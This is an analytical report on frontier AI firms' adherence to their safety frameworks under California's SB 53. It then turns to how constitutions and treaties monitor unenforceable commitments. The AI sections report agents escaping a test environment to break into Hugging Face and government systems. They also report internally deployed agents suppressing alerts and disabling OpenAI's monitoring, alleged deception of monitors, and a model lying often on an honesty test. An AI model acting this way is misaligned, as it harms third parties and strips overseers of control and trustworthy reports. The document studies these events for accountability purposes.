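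OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High because it was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's tests of cyber skill. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. The introduction says that the classification activated "the associated safeguards". Much later, the card describes how OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not stop the model while it was acting, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

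According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that the High rating required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

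In the framework, the words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where they describe how one of the dangers could arise. The safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI's reading does have some support, because the safeguards column is headed "guidelines" and staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how harm could plausibly happen in the particular deployment. If the harm requires autonomy, a model without autonomy might not need the safeguard.

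But the framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make to argue that it is protected against a misaligned model. On that reading, OpenAI should have made the claim in a safeguards report, with evidence, rather than using it as a reason not to need the report. This stricter reading predates the dispute. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though it added "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, wrote in February that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

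### What outsiders could decide from the documents

The documents establish that OpenAI treated the model as High, that its staff used the model internally, and that its monitoring fell short of what a safeguards report would need. The critics' reading of the table is also the more natural one. It is much harder to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy.

OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The card's other results are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attack scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model failed the hardest scenarios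 for evading defences, and solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges in a separate test by Irregular, a security company.

OpenAI also used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had applied the first standard to both, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. This inconsistency seems a more serious problem for OpenAI than the wording of the table, since clearer wording would not have fixed it.

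None of this proves a violation. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, or its internal experts' judgment that the model lacked autonomy. SB 53's good-faith exemption could cover OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework. OpenAI could have avoided most of the legal risk by amending the framework before the release and explaining why. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

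A numerical threshold makes a breach easier to spot, though the company can still dispute whether the threshold applies. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher based on the Midas Project's research, describes such a case at xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

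California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly resolved the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The previous year, he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over other events. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Press accounts of the suit do not mention GPT-5.3-Codex or SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of another statute could still come up.

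### Agents that reached outside systems

The lawsuit centres on AI agents, which are models that can take a series of actions by themselves, such as running programs or visiting websites. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 of OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and got into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this the most serious unwanted behaviour it had detected in its models.

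OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. Bonta has stressed that the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. The same article says that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems during tests.

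The table shows what is publicly known about the timing of these cases. The Anthropic entries are based on Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Developer and systems reached | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Who revealed it | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then the company | Reportedly not SB 53 |
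| OpenAI: Australian government websites | June 2026 | By 16 November 2026 | The state of California, in its complaint, if nobody had done so earlier | Not established |
| OpenAI: websites of two US agencies | Summer 2026 | Late September 2026 | The company, after a review | Not established |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | The company | Reportedly not SB 53 |
| Meta: another company's systems | Unclear | Within days or weeks of OpenAI's announcement | The company | Reportedly not SB 53 |
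| Google: another company's systems | Unclear | By mid-November 2026 | Unclear | Not established |

The two US agencies were the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* says only that the agents "interacted in unexpected ways" with the agencies' websites, which may not have involved a break-in. In the Australian case, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint also describes access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

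Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack within three days because the victim noticed and reported it. They waited at least three months to hear about Anthropic's earliest case, which the company found and disclosed itself. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often taken weeks or months to disclose such breakouts, and that outside researchers found some of them first. A scorer who checked a company's incident record in June 2026 would have seen none of the events in the table, although at least two of them had already happened or begun. Such delays can be innocent, since a company may not know what its agents did until it searches old records.

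### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, says the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not trigger California's reporting rules. The rules did not apply, even though hundreds of agents had attacked another company without being told to, because the Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

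Under the Act, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is physically hurt. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt, and no one has suggested that the damage came close to the Act's threshold for a catastrophe.

The case for exclusion is weaker under the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause doesn't require injury or damage, only that the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reasonably say that its agents escaped through a software flaw without deceiving anybody.

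The state's own complaint makes this less clear. It accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state proved that the agents did this during the Hugging Face attack, and that such deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe, OpenAI might have had to report the attack.

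Another OpenAI disclosure fits the definition better. In early October, the company reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts from OpenAI's own monitoring and disable it. This was apparently ordinary use rather than a test. Whether SB 53 required a report depends on whether the agents used deception and how much the risk of catastrophe had increased. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one because incident reports are confidential.

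A legal duty to report the Hugging Face attack would not have informed the public any sooner. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident (until about 4 August) to tell a state office that could not release the report. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The law's failure to cover such incidents matters more when the victim notices nothing and the company would rather stay silent. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same gap. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to such incidents.

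### What the attack says about the February dispute

The attack revived the argument about misalignment safeguards. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026), some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the protections for large-scale internal deployment, which the Midas Project had found missing in February.

Within six months of OpenAI's statement that the safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy, its agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had directed and that lasted about two and a half days. The attack closely matches the framework's description of long-range autonomy and shows that the danger was real. It is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, because the agents in July ran on newer models.

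In a letter of 4 August on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. This part of the failure had little to do with how anyone read the framework. A scorer could not have learned this from any document OpenAI published that spring, and only someone with access to the environment could have checked whether it was isolated.

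The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached "Critical", the threshold above High. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. A model could reach the threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. OpenAI said its agents had used stolen credentials and one previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. A single attack is a warning sign, but it does not show that a model could do the same to many well-defended, critical systems.

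### Reports that arrive after the model

Companies have also been late with routine reports. In late March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without a model card, and published the card about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but it described this release as experimental. Critics replied that anyone could use the model.

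A similar question came up on 12 February 2026, when Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

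If that inference is right, the public had access to a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to a report on the old one. But the inference rests on the timing and the scores, and Google may well have done the additional tests before the release, as it said. A company that reports late may still have run its tests, but outsiders cannot check this during the first days or weeks, when many people start using the model.

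For most releases, SB 53's deadline for transparency reports now prohibits a delay like the three-week gap of 2025. Companies could still argue that they don't have to publish a report because an update is not a substantial modification, or because they released an experimental version mainly for evaluation.

### The penalty for candour

OpenAI looks worse than any competitor in the public record of agent incidents, but it also seems to have searched harder for incidents than most companies have said they did. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorized activity by its agents, and it was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for more. Infobae reports that the search used about 7,000 graphics processors, cost more than $500,000 a day and could take months.

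The results of such a search can be used against the company. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. When Bonta announced the lawsuit, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem found at every major AI company, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

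The number of incidents a company discloses depends on three things:

incidents disclosed = incidents that occurred × share the company finds × share of those it discloses

Suppose one company has 100 incidents, finds 90% of them and discloses 90% of those. It will report 81. A second company has 200 incidents, finds 10% and discloses 20% of those, so it will report four. The second had twice as many incidents, but anyone comparing the published numbers would think the first was about 20 times worse.

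The real figures are easy to misread in this way. OpenAI's total is more than 80, while Anthropic had reported four cases by the autumn. Even if both companies are equally candid, the two numbers count different things. Anthropic's are cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's include any loss of control during testing, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that has reported nothing may have safer agents, weaker monitoring or a stricter legal department.

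OpenAI's complaint has limits, though. It gave the figure of 80 to a prosecutor's office that was looking into its conduct, so the disclosure was not pure openness. The state also accuses it of disclosing too little. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An admission is still good evidence about the company that makes it. Losing control of agents 80 times is serious even if a competitor has lost control more often and kept quiet, though the number cannot be used to rank the two.

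The financial penalty for candour may be small. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, less than the cost of one day of OpenAI's search. The court could count violations in a way that makes the total much higher. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. But other companies can see that a long list of self-reported incidents ended up in a lawsuit, and their lawyers may advise them to search less thoroughly or define an incident more narrowly.

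Who first discovered each incident is often more informative than the total number of incidents. A company that finds most of its incidents itself probably has monitoring that works reasonably well, even if the list is long. If victims or outside researchers keep finding them first, the company is missing things or hiding them. By this standard, the Hugging Face attack counts heavily against OpenAI. The incidents OpenAI found by searching its own records reflect well on its present efforts but badly on its earlier monitoring. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such behaviour and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If it keeps that promise, its reported total will rise faster than that of a company with no such policy.

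### Are stated commitments a guide to practice?

The Future of Life Institute has argued for some time that companies' commitments reveal little about their practices. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) summarized the institute's index of that winter. In the index, the companies fell far short of emerging global standards despite their public commitments, mainly because implementation was uneven in depth, specificity and quality.

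This finding supports the institute's title less well than it seems, because a company that made modest promises can keep them all and still fall short of a global standard. The events of 2026 are better evidence for the institute's view. OpenAI had one of the more detailed frameworks in the industry, and in the summer of 2026 the institute's panel gave that framework the second-highest grade. The panel's evidence ended on 3 June, about five weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and nothing in the grade would have led a reader to expect the attack.

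Still, critics could challenge OpenAI in February only because it had published a framework specific enough to break and a system card that disclosed enough to compare with it. The same is true of xAI's honesty threshold. Without these documents, the Midas Project could have said that the releases seemed reckless, but not that they contradicted the companies' own rules. The state also relies on OpenAI's publications in its lawsuit, where it contrasts the company's safety promises with its later reports on its agents, including the October report on disabled monitoring.

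Checking companies against their own reports puts the more precise ones at a disadvantage, because it is easier to catch them failing to apply the safeguards they describe. Gallagher expects Anthropic to pass any audit against the compliance framework it wrote for SB 53, because she thinks the company designed it to be easy to pass. If she is right, a clean record under that framework would be worth less than OpenAI's disputed record under a more demanding one.

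The admissions were the most useful passages for predicting what happened in July. In the February system card, OpenAI warned that strong cyber skills made its own internal use of models a source of risk, and acknowledged that its monitoring could not prevent harm. That passage gave a better idea of where OpenAI was vulnerable than the claim that the safeguards were active, though this is easier to see with hindsight. Companies may stop writing such passages if every admission becomes evidence in a lawsuit.

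## How have constitutions monitored principles that courts cannot enforce?

Directive principles, or directives, are constitutional goals that citizens usually cannot sue over. Typical examples are free schooling, safe working conditions and a fairer distribution of wealth. In *Constitutional Directives*, Khaitan (2019) counted about 36 constitutions with directives, from Ireland's of 1937 to Nepal's of 2015, including some that replaced others in the count. All of them promise some social minimum, such as education or health care, and about 15 call for redistributing income and wealth.

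Most of these constitutions leave it to politicians and voters to check whether the government is pursuing the constitution's goals. A few require the government to report on its progress. South Africa, which chose enforceable rights over directive principles, has an independent commission ask the government about its progress.

### Why drafters kept the courts out

Article 45 of the Irish constitution sets out principles of social policy for the "general guidance" of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. Parliament alone is responsible for applying them in legislation, and courts must disregard them. One principle is that the state should try to keep poverty from forcing people into work unsuited to their age or strength.

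According to *Understanding 'Shall' And 'Shall Endeavour' In Directive Principles Under Indian Constitution* (Dubey, 2025), an early draft of India's constitution also described its directive principles as general guidance that no court could recognise. Several members of the assembly that wrote the constitution, including K. T. Shah and Hansa Mehta, doubted that such principles would have much effect, and the committee reworded the clause. The final version, Article 37, still prevents courts from enforcing the principles, but it calls them "nevertheless fundamental in the governance of the country" and gives the state a duty to apply them when it makes laws.

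The assembly left out enforcement mainly for practical reasons. B. N. Rau, who advised the assembly, wrote that some rights need positive action by the state, which can guarantee them only as far as that action is practicable. A judge can order the police to release a prisoner, but can't give a poor country enough teachers by next year. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting, described the directives as instructions to future legislatures and governments. The assembly also rejected an amendment to set fixed deadlines, although the directive on schooling had a ten-year target.

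Dubey argues that the drafters chose their verbs carefully. For example, the state "shall promote" the interests of disadvantaged groups, but only "shall endeavour" to secure a single civil code for all citizens. He concludes that governments cannot postpone duties of the first kind. That is hard to reconcile with Article 37, since no court would order a government that postponed such a duty to act. The wording still matters for judging a government's record, because a government that tries and fails has broken a promise to achieve something but may have kept a promise to try.

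Khaitan finds two duties in every directive. The state must start trying at once, and it must fully reach the goal by some later date, which the constitution usually does not specify. A state that does nothing breaches the first duty, and an observer can often detect that. The second duty is much harder to monitor, because without a date a government can always reply that it needs more time.

Zambia's directives, as amended in 1996, left even more to the government. According to the text in ICT Policy Africa's *Directive Principles of State Policy and the Duties of a Citizen*, the state had to observe them only as far as its resources allowed or the general welfare unavoidably demanded, "as may be determined by Cabinet". If the cabinet neglected a directive, it could therefore decide that there was no money for it, and even a complete and accurate report would have shown no breach.

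### Are directives a design defect?

Critics' main objection to directives that courts cannot enforce is that a constitution should constrain the government, and a provision seems to constrain nobody if the government alone decides whether it has obeyed it. The title of a 2007 article by the legal scholar Jeffrey Usman called such non-justiciable directives "a constitutional design defect". Other scholars have dismissed directives as moral appeals with no practical effect. Writing about Nigeria in 1983, Obinna Okere regretted that the country didn't even have a special council to enforce its directives, as France has for its constitution.

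It can also be hard to establish that a government has breached a principle. The philosopher John Rawls thought that a constitution should leave out his own principle of economic justice, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, partly because citizens could not be certain when a government had violated it. A parliament or newspaper that took the court's place would face the same difficulty. Even if a report on inequality were accurate in every detail, its readers might still disagree about whether the government had done enough.

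Lael Weis replied to the critics in 2017. As Khaitan presents her view, directives place binding obligations on the state even though their drafters did not design them for courts to enforce directly. The obligation falls mainly on the legislature, which has to turn the directive's goal into law. Weis also pointed out that the legislature gains some influence over how the constitution is interpreted when it passes such a law, because it is proposing a reading of the directive.

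Khaitan agrees that directives are binding, and regards their unenforceability in court as an answer to the common democratic objection that constitutions let past generations dictate policy to the living. A directive takes effect only if a later majority chooses to legislate, so the living must also consent. But a majority that does not care about the directive's goal can ignore it.

His evidence that politicians do care comes from India. At least 131 statutes passed since 1950 explicitly cite the directives, as do at least eight constitutional amendments. Parties also use the directives against each other. In its 1989 manifesto, the Bharatiya Janata Party accused the government of forgetting them, and in 2014 the party promised to carry out the directive on a civil code.

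This is decent evidence that the directives have influenced political debate, but weaker evidence that they changed policy. About 47 of the 131 statutes date from 1969 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's left-wing politics might well have led to similar laws anyway. Khaitan accepts that legislatures sometimes cite a directive for strategic reasons, because Indian courts are more lenient towards laws that carry one out. The count also includes only the occasions when a legislature acted, so it cannot show how often governments did not act on a directive.

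Ireland's directives seem to have had almost no effect. Khaitan argues that directives matter in politics only if their goals are both controversial and largely unmet. Article 45 drew on a papal encyclical of 1931 that had already inspired several Irish statutes, and the state could "secure" welfare by leaving much of it to the Catholic Church. Most politicians already accepted this programme, so few needed the constitution's support for it. If he is right, the same clause could work in one country and do nothing in another, so an outsider cannot tell from the wording alone whether a government takes it seriously.

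### Directives as a concession to the losing side

Directives may also be useful before anyone carries them out. Khaitan (2018) argues in *Directive Principles and the Expressive Accommodation of Ideological Dissenters* that they helped win support for India's constitution from people who had lost the argument over its contents. The draft was broadly liberal, democratic and secular, and socialists, followers of Gandhi and cultural nationalists found little of their own programmes in it.

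These ideological groups believed that they spoke for the whole nation and would eventually win, so they wanted the constitution to recognise their goals and leave room to pursue them later. The directives gave them that recognition without requiring their opponents to do anything immediately. An ethnic or religious minority that expects to lose every election instead wants guarantees, such as reserved seats or a veto.

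The drafters also limited their concessions. They placed the directive against slaughtering cows, which many Hindus wanted for religious reasons, under a general duty to organise farming on scientific lines, and the directive against alcohol under a duty to improve health and nutrition. A legislature that wanted to go further would have to deal with these limits and with the fundamental rights that courts could enforce.

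Khaitan's argument is a good answer to the charge that directives are useless, at least in India's case, though Khaitan doesn't claim they served the same purpose elsewhere. It does not show that governments later did what the directives required. But it does suggest why monitoring is so hard. Opposing groups could agree on the text partly because it left the difficult decisions for later. A precise target with a date would have been easier to monitor, but it might have driven one side away from the negotiations.

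### How Indian courts gave the directives legal effect

Article 37 stops Indian courts from enforcing directives, but courts can still consider them. In 1951, the Supreme Court held that directives had to give way to fundamental rights. Judges later treated the two as parts of a whole, and came to regard the harmony between them as a basic feature of the constitution, which even an amendment cannot remove.

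Khaitan describes several ways the directives now affect cases. When a statute has two possible meanings, judges have often preferred the one that furthers a directive. They also use directives to decide whether a restriction on a fundamental right is reasonable. For example, if a state takes land from large owners to give to poor farmers, and the owners complain that this violates a right to property, a directive in favour of equality helps the state show that its aim was legitimate. But if the state had not passed such a law, the farmers could not have used the same directive to demand one.

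Courts have resisted Parliament's attempts to rule out all judicial review of laws that carry out directives, and they can still strike down such a law if it clearly conflicts with a fundamental right.

India's constitutional directive on schooling eventually became an enforceable right. From 1950, it required the state to try to provide free and compulsory education within ten years. The state missed the deadline without any legal consequence. The deadline made the failure easy to see, but until 1993 only the politicians responsible had much power to correct it. That year, the Supreme Court used the directive to find a right to primary education within the right to life and personal liberty, which courts can enforce. A constitutional amendment later made education a fundamental right explicitly.

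Khaitan concludes from such cases that whether a provision is a right or a directive depends on how a country's institutions treat it, while Weis thinks it depends on the provision's structure. The disagreement matters for monitoring because, if Khaitan is right, a government cannot be sure that a promise will stay out of court. That gives it some reason to take an unenforceable duty seriously, and perhaps also to be careful about what it admits.

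### Ghana's annual report

Article 34(2) of Ghana's 1992 constitution, in *The Directive Principles of State Policy*, requires the president to report to Parliament "at least once a year all the steps taken" to realise the directives. It specifically names basic human rights, a healthy economy, work, health care and education. The article does not set a date for the report, require it to be in writing or provide a penalty for a president who fails to make it.

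*Developmental Constitutionalism and the Fourth Branch* (Atuguba and Young, 2023) describes Ghana's directives as justiciable in principle, with courts giving them limited effect alongside the rights that the constitution expressly protects. But Parliament was responsible for monitoring the government's general progress.

In about 2000, Ghana's Parliament debated whether the president had ever submitted the annual report that Article 34(2) required. Nana Akufo-Addo, then the opposition's spokesman on constitutional affairs, moved that the president should comply with the article. According to Modern Ghana's *President to comply with the provisions of Article 34 (2)*, he said no report had arrived in the seven years since parliamentary government began.

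Members of the majority argued that the president already complied through the state of the nation address that Article 67 requires, and that ministers added to this by making statements and answering questions in the chamber. They did not produce a report. Some of them called the motion "frivolous" and "bogus". The deputy speaker put off the vote.

The majority's reading has some support in the text, because the constitution obliges the president "to report", which a person can do in a speech, whereas Akufo-Addo was asking for an annual document. But an ordinary address would be unlikely to cover "all the steps taken" towards every directive, because the chapter ranges from rural development and adult literacy to sport and the protection of historic sites. A president could speak for an hour about the economy and leave out most of these goals, and members would have to work out for themselves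 which ones were missing.

Article 34(2) of Ghana's constitution requires the president to report to Parliament, but a majority of members saw no need for a report. Members who support a president have little reason to demand a list of the goals that the government has neglected. The opposition has good reason to demand one, but could not compel it without votes from the president's supporters. Atuguba and Young describe Ghana's executive as far more powerful than its legislature and judiciary, an imbalance that makes this weakness worse.

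Article 36(5), in the same chapter, is more exact. It gives a new president two years to present Parliament with a programme of economic and social policies, so anyone can check whether the president met the deadline. However, the programme sets out what the government intends to do, and presenting it on time does not show that the government has carried it out.

A dispute from Akufo-Addo's own presidency shows how much a deadline helps. Ghana's Presidential Office Act separately requires an annual report within three months of the end of the financial year. In Class FM's *Failure to comply with Presidential Office Act 'reprehensible'*, the member of parliament Samuel Okudzeto Ablakwa complained that a search in Parliament had found no report for 2023 by the deadline at the end of March. People could understand the complaint without first settling what counts as a report. But if Ablakwa was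 right, the president still missed the deadline, and Ablakwa's remedy was a public protest much like the one Akufo-Addo had made.

### Uganda, Nepal and Thailand

Uganda's 1995 constitution contains a very similar duty. Its national objectives require the president to report "to Parliament and the nation" at least once a year on all steps taken to realise them. Naming the nation improves on Ghana's wording because it gives citizens and journalists grounds to expect a report even if Parliament doesn't ask for one. But the president must also give Parliament a yearly address on the state of the nation. As in Ghana, a government could claim that this address was the report, and the constitution has no list of required questions that would expose the gaps.

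Two newer constitutions try to make parliamentary scrutiny more regular. Khaitan notes that Nepal's government must present an annual report on how it is carrying out the directives, and that a parliamentary committee monitors this work. A committee has a narrower job than a whole parliament and can return to the same subject each year. It may also include opposition members, although a governing party with a majority on the committee could still protect its ministers from awkward questions.

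Thailand's 2017 constitution requires a new cabinet to state its policies to the National Assembly within 15 days of taking office, and those policies must be consistent with the directives. The deadline is short and easy to check. But the cabinet has to describe only its plans, before it has any results, and it could later abandon them.

Khaitan was cautious about both arrangements in 2019. He thought the reports might become as important in politics as the annual budget, or might become another formality for the legislature. The budget is a demanding comparison, because a government that fails to get its budget through parliament may run out of money to spend, whereas one that files a poor report on its directives can carry on as before.

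### South Africa's commission

South Africa's drafters thought directives were too weak for the changes they wanted after apartheid. The 1996 constitution instead made several social rights enforceable in court. Under section 184(3), the South African Human Rights Commission also "must require relevant organs of state" to supply information every year on the measures they have taken towards the rights to housing, health care, food, water, social security, education and the environment.

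The government therefore does not decide alone what to report. The commission chooses the questions and the departments that must answer them, and can ask about failures that ministers would not have mentioned in a speech. Its detailed questionnaires, which it called protocols, made omissions easier to identify, because a reader can spot a blank answer to a question about rural clinics more easily than the absence of the subject from a report.

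The commission did not always get good answers, even when it asked better questions. In the early rounds, many departments replied late or incompletely, and they often described policies and budgets when the commission wanted to know how many people had gained access to a house or clean water. The commission can legally summon officials and demand documents, so when a department doesn't reply, it can do more than complain in parliament. A summons is less useful when a department replies on time but only describes its policies, or has never collected the figures.

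The courts also put pressure on the state. In *Grootboom* (2000), the Constitutional Court found the state's housing programme unreasonable because it made no provision for people in desperate need. It also expected the commission to monitor how the state responded to the judgment. After that case, a department answering questions about housing knew that a court could review its policies. South Africa is therefore an imperfect guide to what reporting can achieve alone, since any improvement in the state's conduct could have come from the commission's questions, the threat of litigation, or both.

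### What Ghana's reformers would change

Ghana has considered fixing its reporting duty. Opoku (2026) reports in *Third Time Could Be a Charm* that a committee reviewing the constitution delivered its final report to President John Mahama on 22 December 2025, after nearly a year of consultations. He describes the review as the third attempt at constitutional reform, so the proposals may not become law.

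The Constitution Review Committee's *Final Recommendations of the CRC Presented to President Mahama* (2026) would require the president to present an annual written report on each directive, showing measurable progress, challenges and corrective measures. The report would be due even if the state of the nation address covered the same ground, which would settle the argument of 2000 in Akufo-Addo's favour. The need to spell this out a quarter of a century later suggests that the existing duty had not produced the kind of account he wanted.

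The table compares the proposal with the duties already in force.

| Duty | Named reader | Date | Set questions | Consequence for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, Article 34(2) | Parliament | At least once a year, with no fixed day | Five subjects named, but no format | None stated |
| Ghana, as the committee proposes | Parliament | Every year, with no fixed day | Progress, challenges and corrective measures for each goal | Possibly a court case |
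| Uganda, national objectives | Parliament and the nation | At least once a year, with no fixed day | None | None stated |
| South Africa, section 184(3) | The human rights commission | Every year, when the commission asks | The commission's own | A legal summons |

The entry on a possible court case comes from a separate Constitution Review Committee recommendation, on national planning, which would make constitutional duties of "disclosure, alignment, explanation, and planning coherence" enforceable in court. If judges applied this to the annual report, a citizen could sue a president who failed to produce one. The judge would only have to establish whether the report existed and covered the required subjects, which is much easier than deciding whether the government had spent enough on health care. That would avoid most of the difficulties that led drafters to keep directives out of court.

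The committee would also require parties and presidential candidates to publish programmes for fulfilling the directives at least six months before a general election, with estimated costs and sources of funding. The National Development Planning Commission would certify whether each programme was formally consistent with the directives and the national plan, and make the result public. It could not rank the programmes or comment on their merits, so an unrealistic programme could pass as long as it addressed the right goals.

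This commission might not be very independent. Atuguba and Young point out that the president currently appoints it and that it answers to the president. The finance minister and the governor of the central bank would remain members. The commission would also monitor and evaluate progress on the national plan, so it would probably hold much of the evidence behind the president's annual report.

The report would still go to Parliament, and in its recommendation on the report, the committee does not name anyone to check the claims. If the president's party had a majority, its members could accept a thin report as readily as their predecessors accepted a speech. A court might order that a missing chapter be supplied, but it would find it much harder to deal with a misleading chapter that was submitted on time.

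## How are states monitored on international promises that cannot be enforced?

An annual report to a national parliament may go to people who owe their seats to the government they are supposed to check. International systems add readers from outside the country, who can ask questions and publish criticism but can't fine a state or order it to act. In *The Proof is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2020) call self-reporting the most common form of "enforcement" (their quotation marks) in international law.

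The Paris Agreement, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the United Nations human rights committees all depend on reports from states. They differ in what a state must do besides report. Under the Paris Agreement, a state must make a real attempt to meet a climate target that it chose itself. A member of the ILO may have no further duty. A state that has ratified a human rights treaty must comply with all of it, though the committee that reads its reports can't force it to.

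### Climate targets under the Paris Agreement

Each country that joins the Paris Agreement sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. It must take measures aimed at meeting the target, but it does not violate the agreement if they fail. Article 13 adds a firmer duty to report.

Every two years, a country files a biennial transparency report. According to *Biennial Transparency Reports*, a web page of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), these reports include an inventory of emissions, progress towards the country's target, its policies, and its financial support for other countries. The guidelines also prescribe common tables. The UK government (2024) published its first report four days before the deadline, with these tables and a separate document on the inventory.

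A team of technical experts then checks whether the report follows the guidelines, considers the country's progress towards its target, and lists improvements for the next report. The team isn't allowed to judge whether the target is ambitious enough or the country's policies are adequate. Article 13 requires the whole process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Other governments question the country in a second stage, which UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *CBIT-GSP supports 46 countries in first Biennial Transparency Report submissions* calls a facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. If a country fails to file a mandatory report, a separate compliance committee can take up the matter but can't impose a penalty.

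Each country also chooses the indicators it uses to track its target. Suppose one country promises to cut its total emissions by 40%, and another promises to cut its emissions per dollar of output by 40%. If the second country's economy doubles in size, it can keep its promise while its emissions rise by 20%. Both countries would report full success in the same kind of table. Outsiders can use the tables to follow each country over time, but not to tell which country did more.

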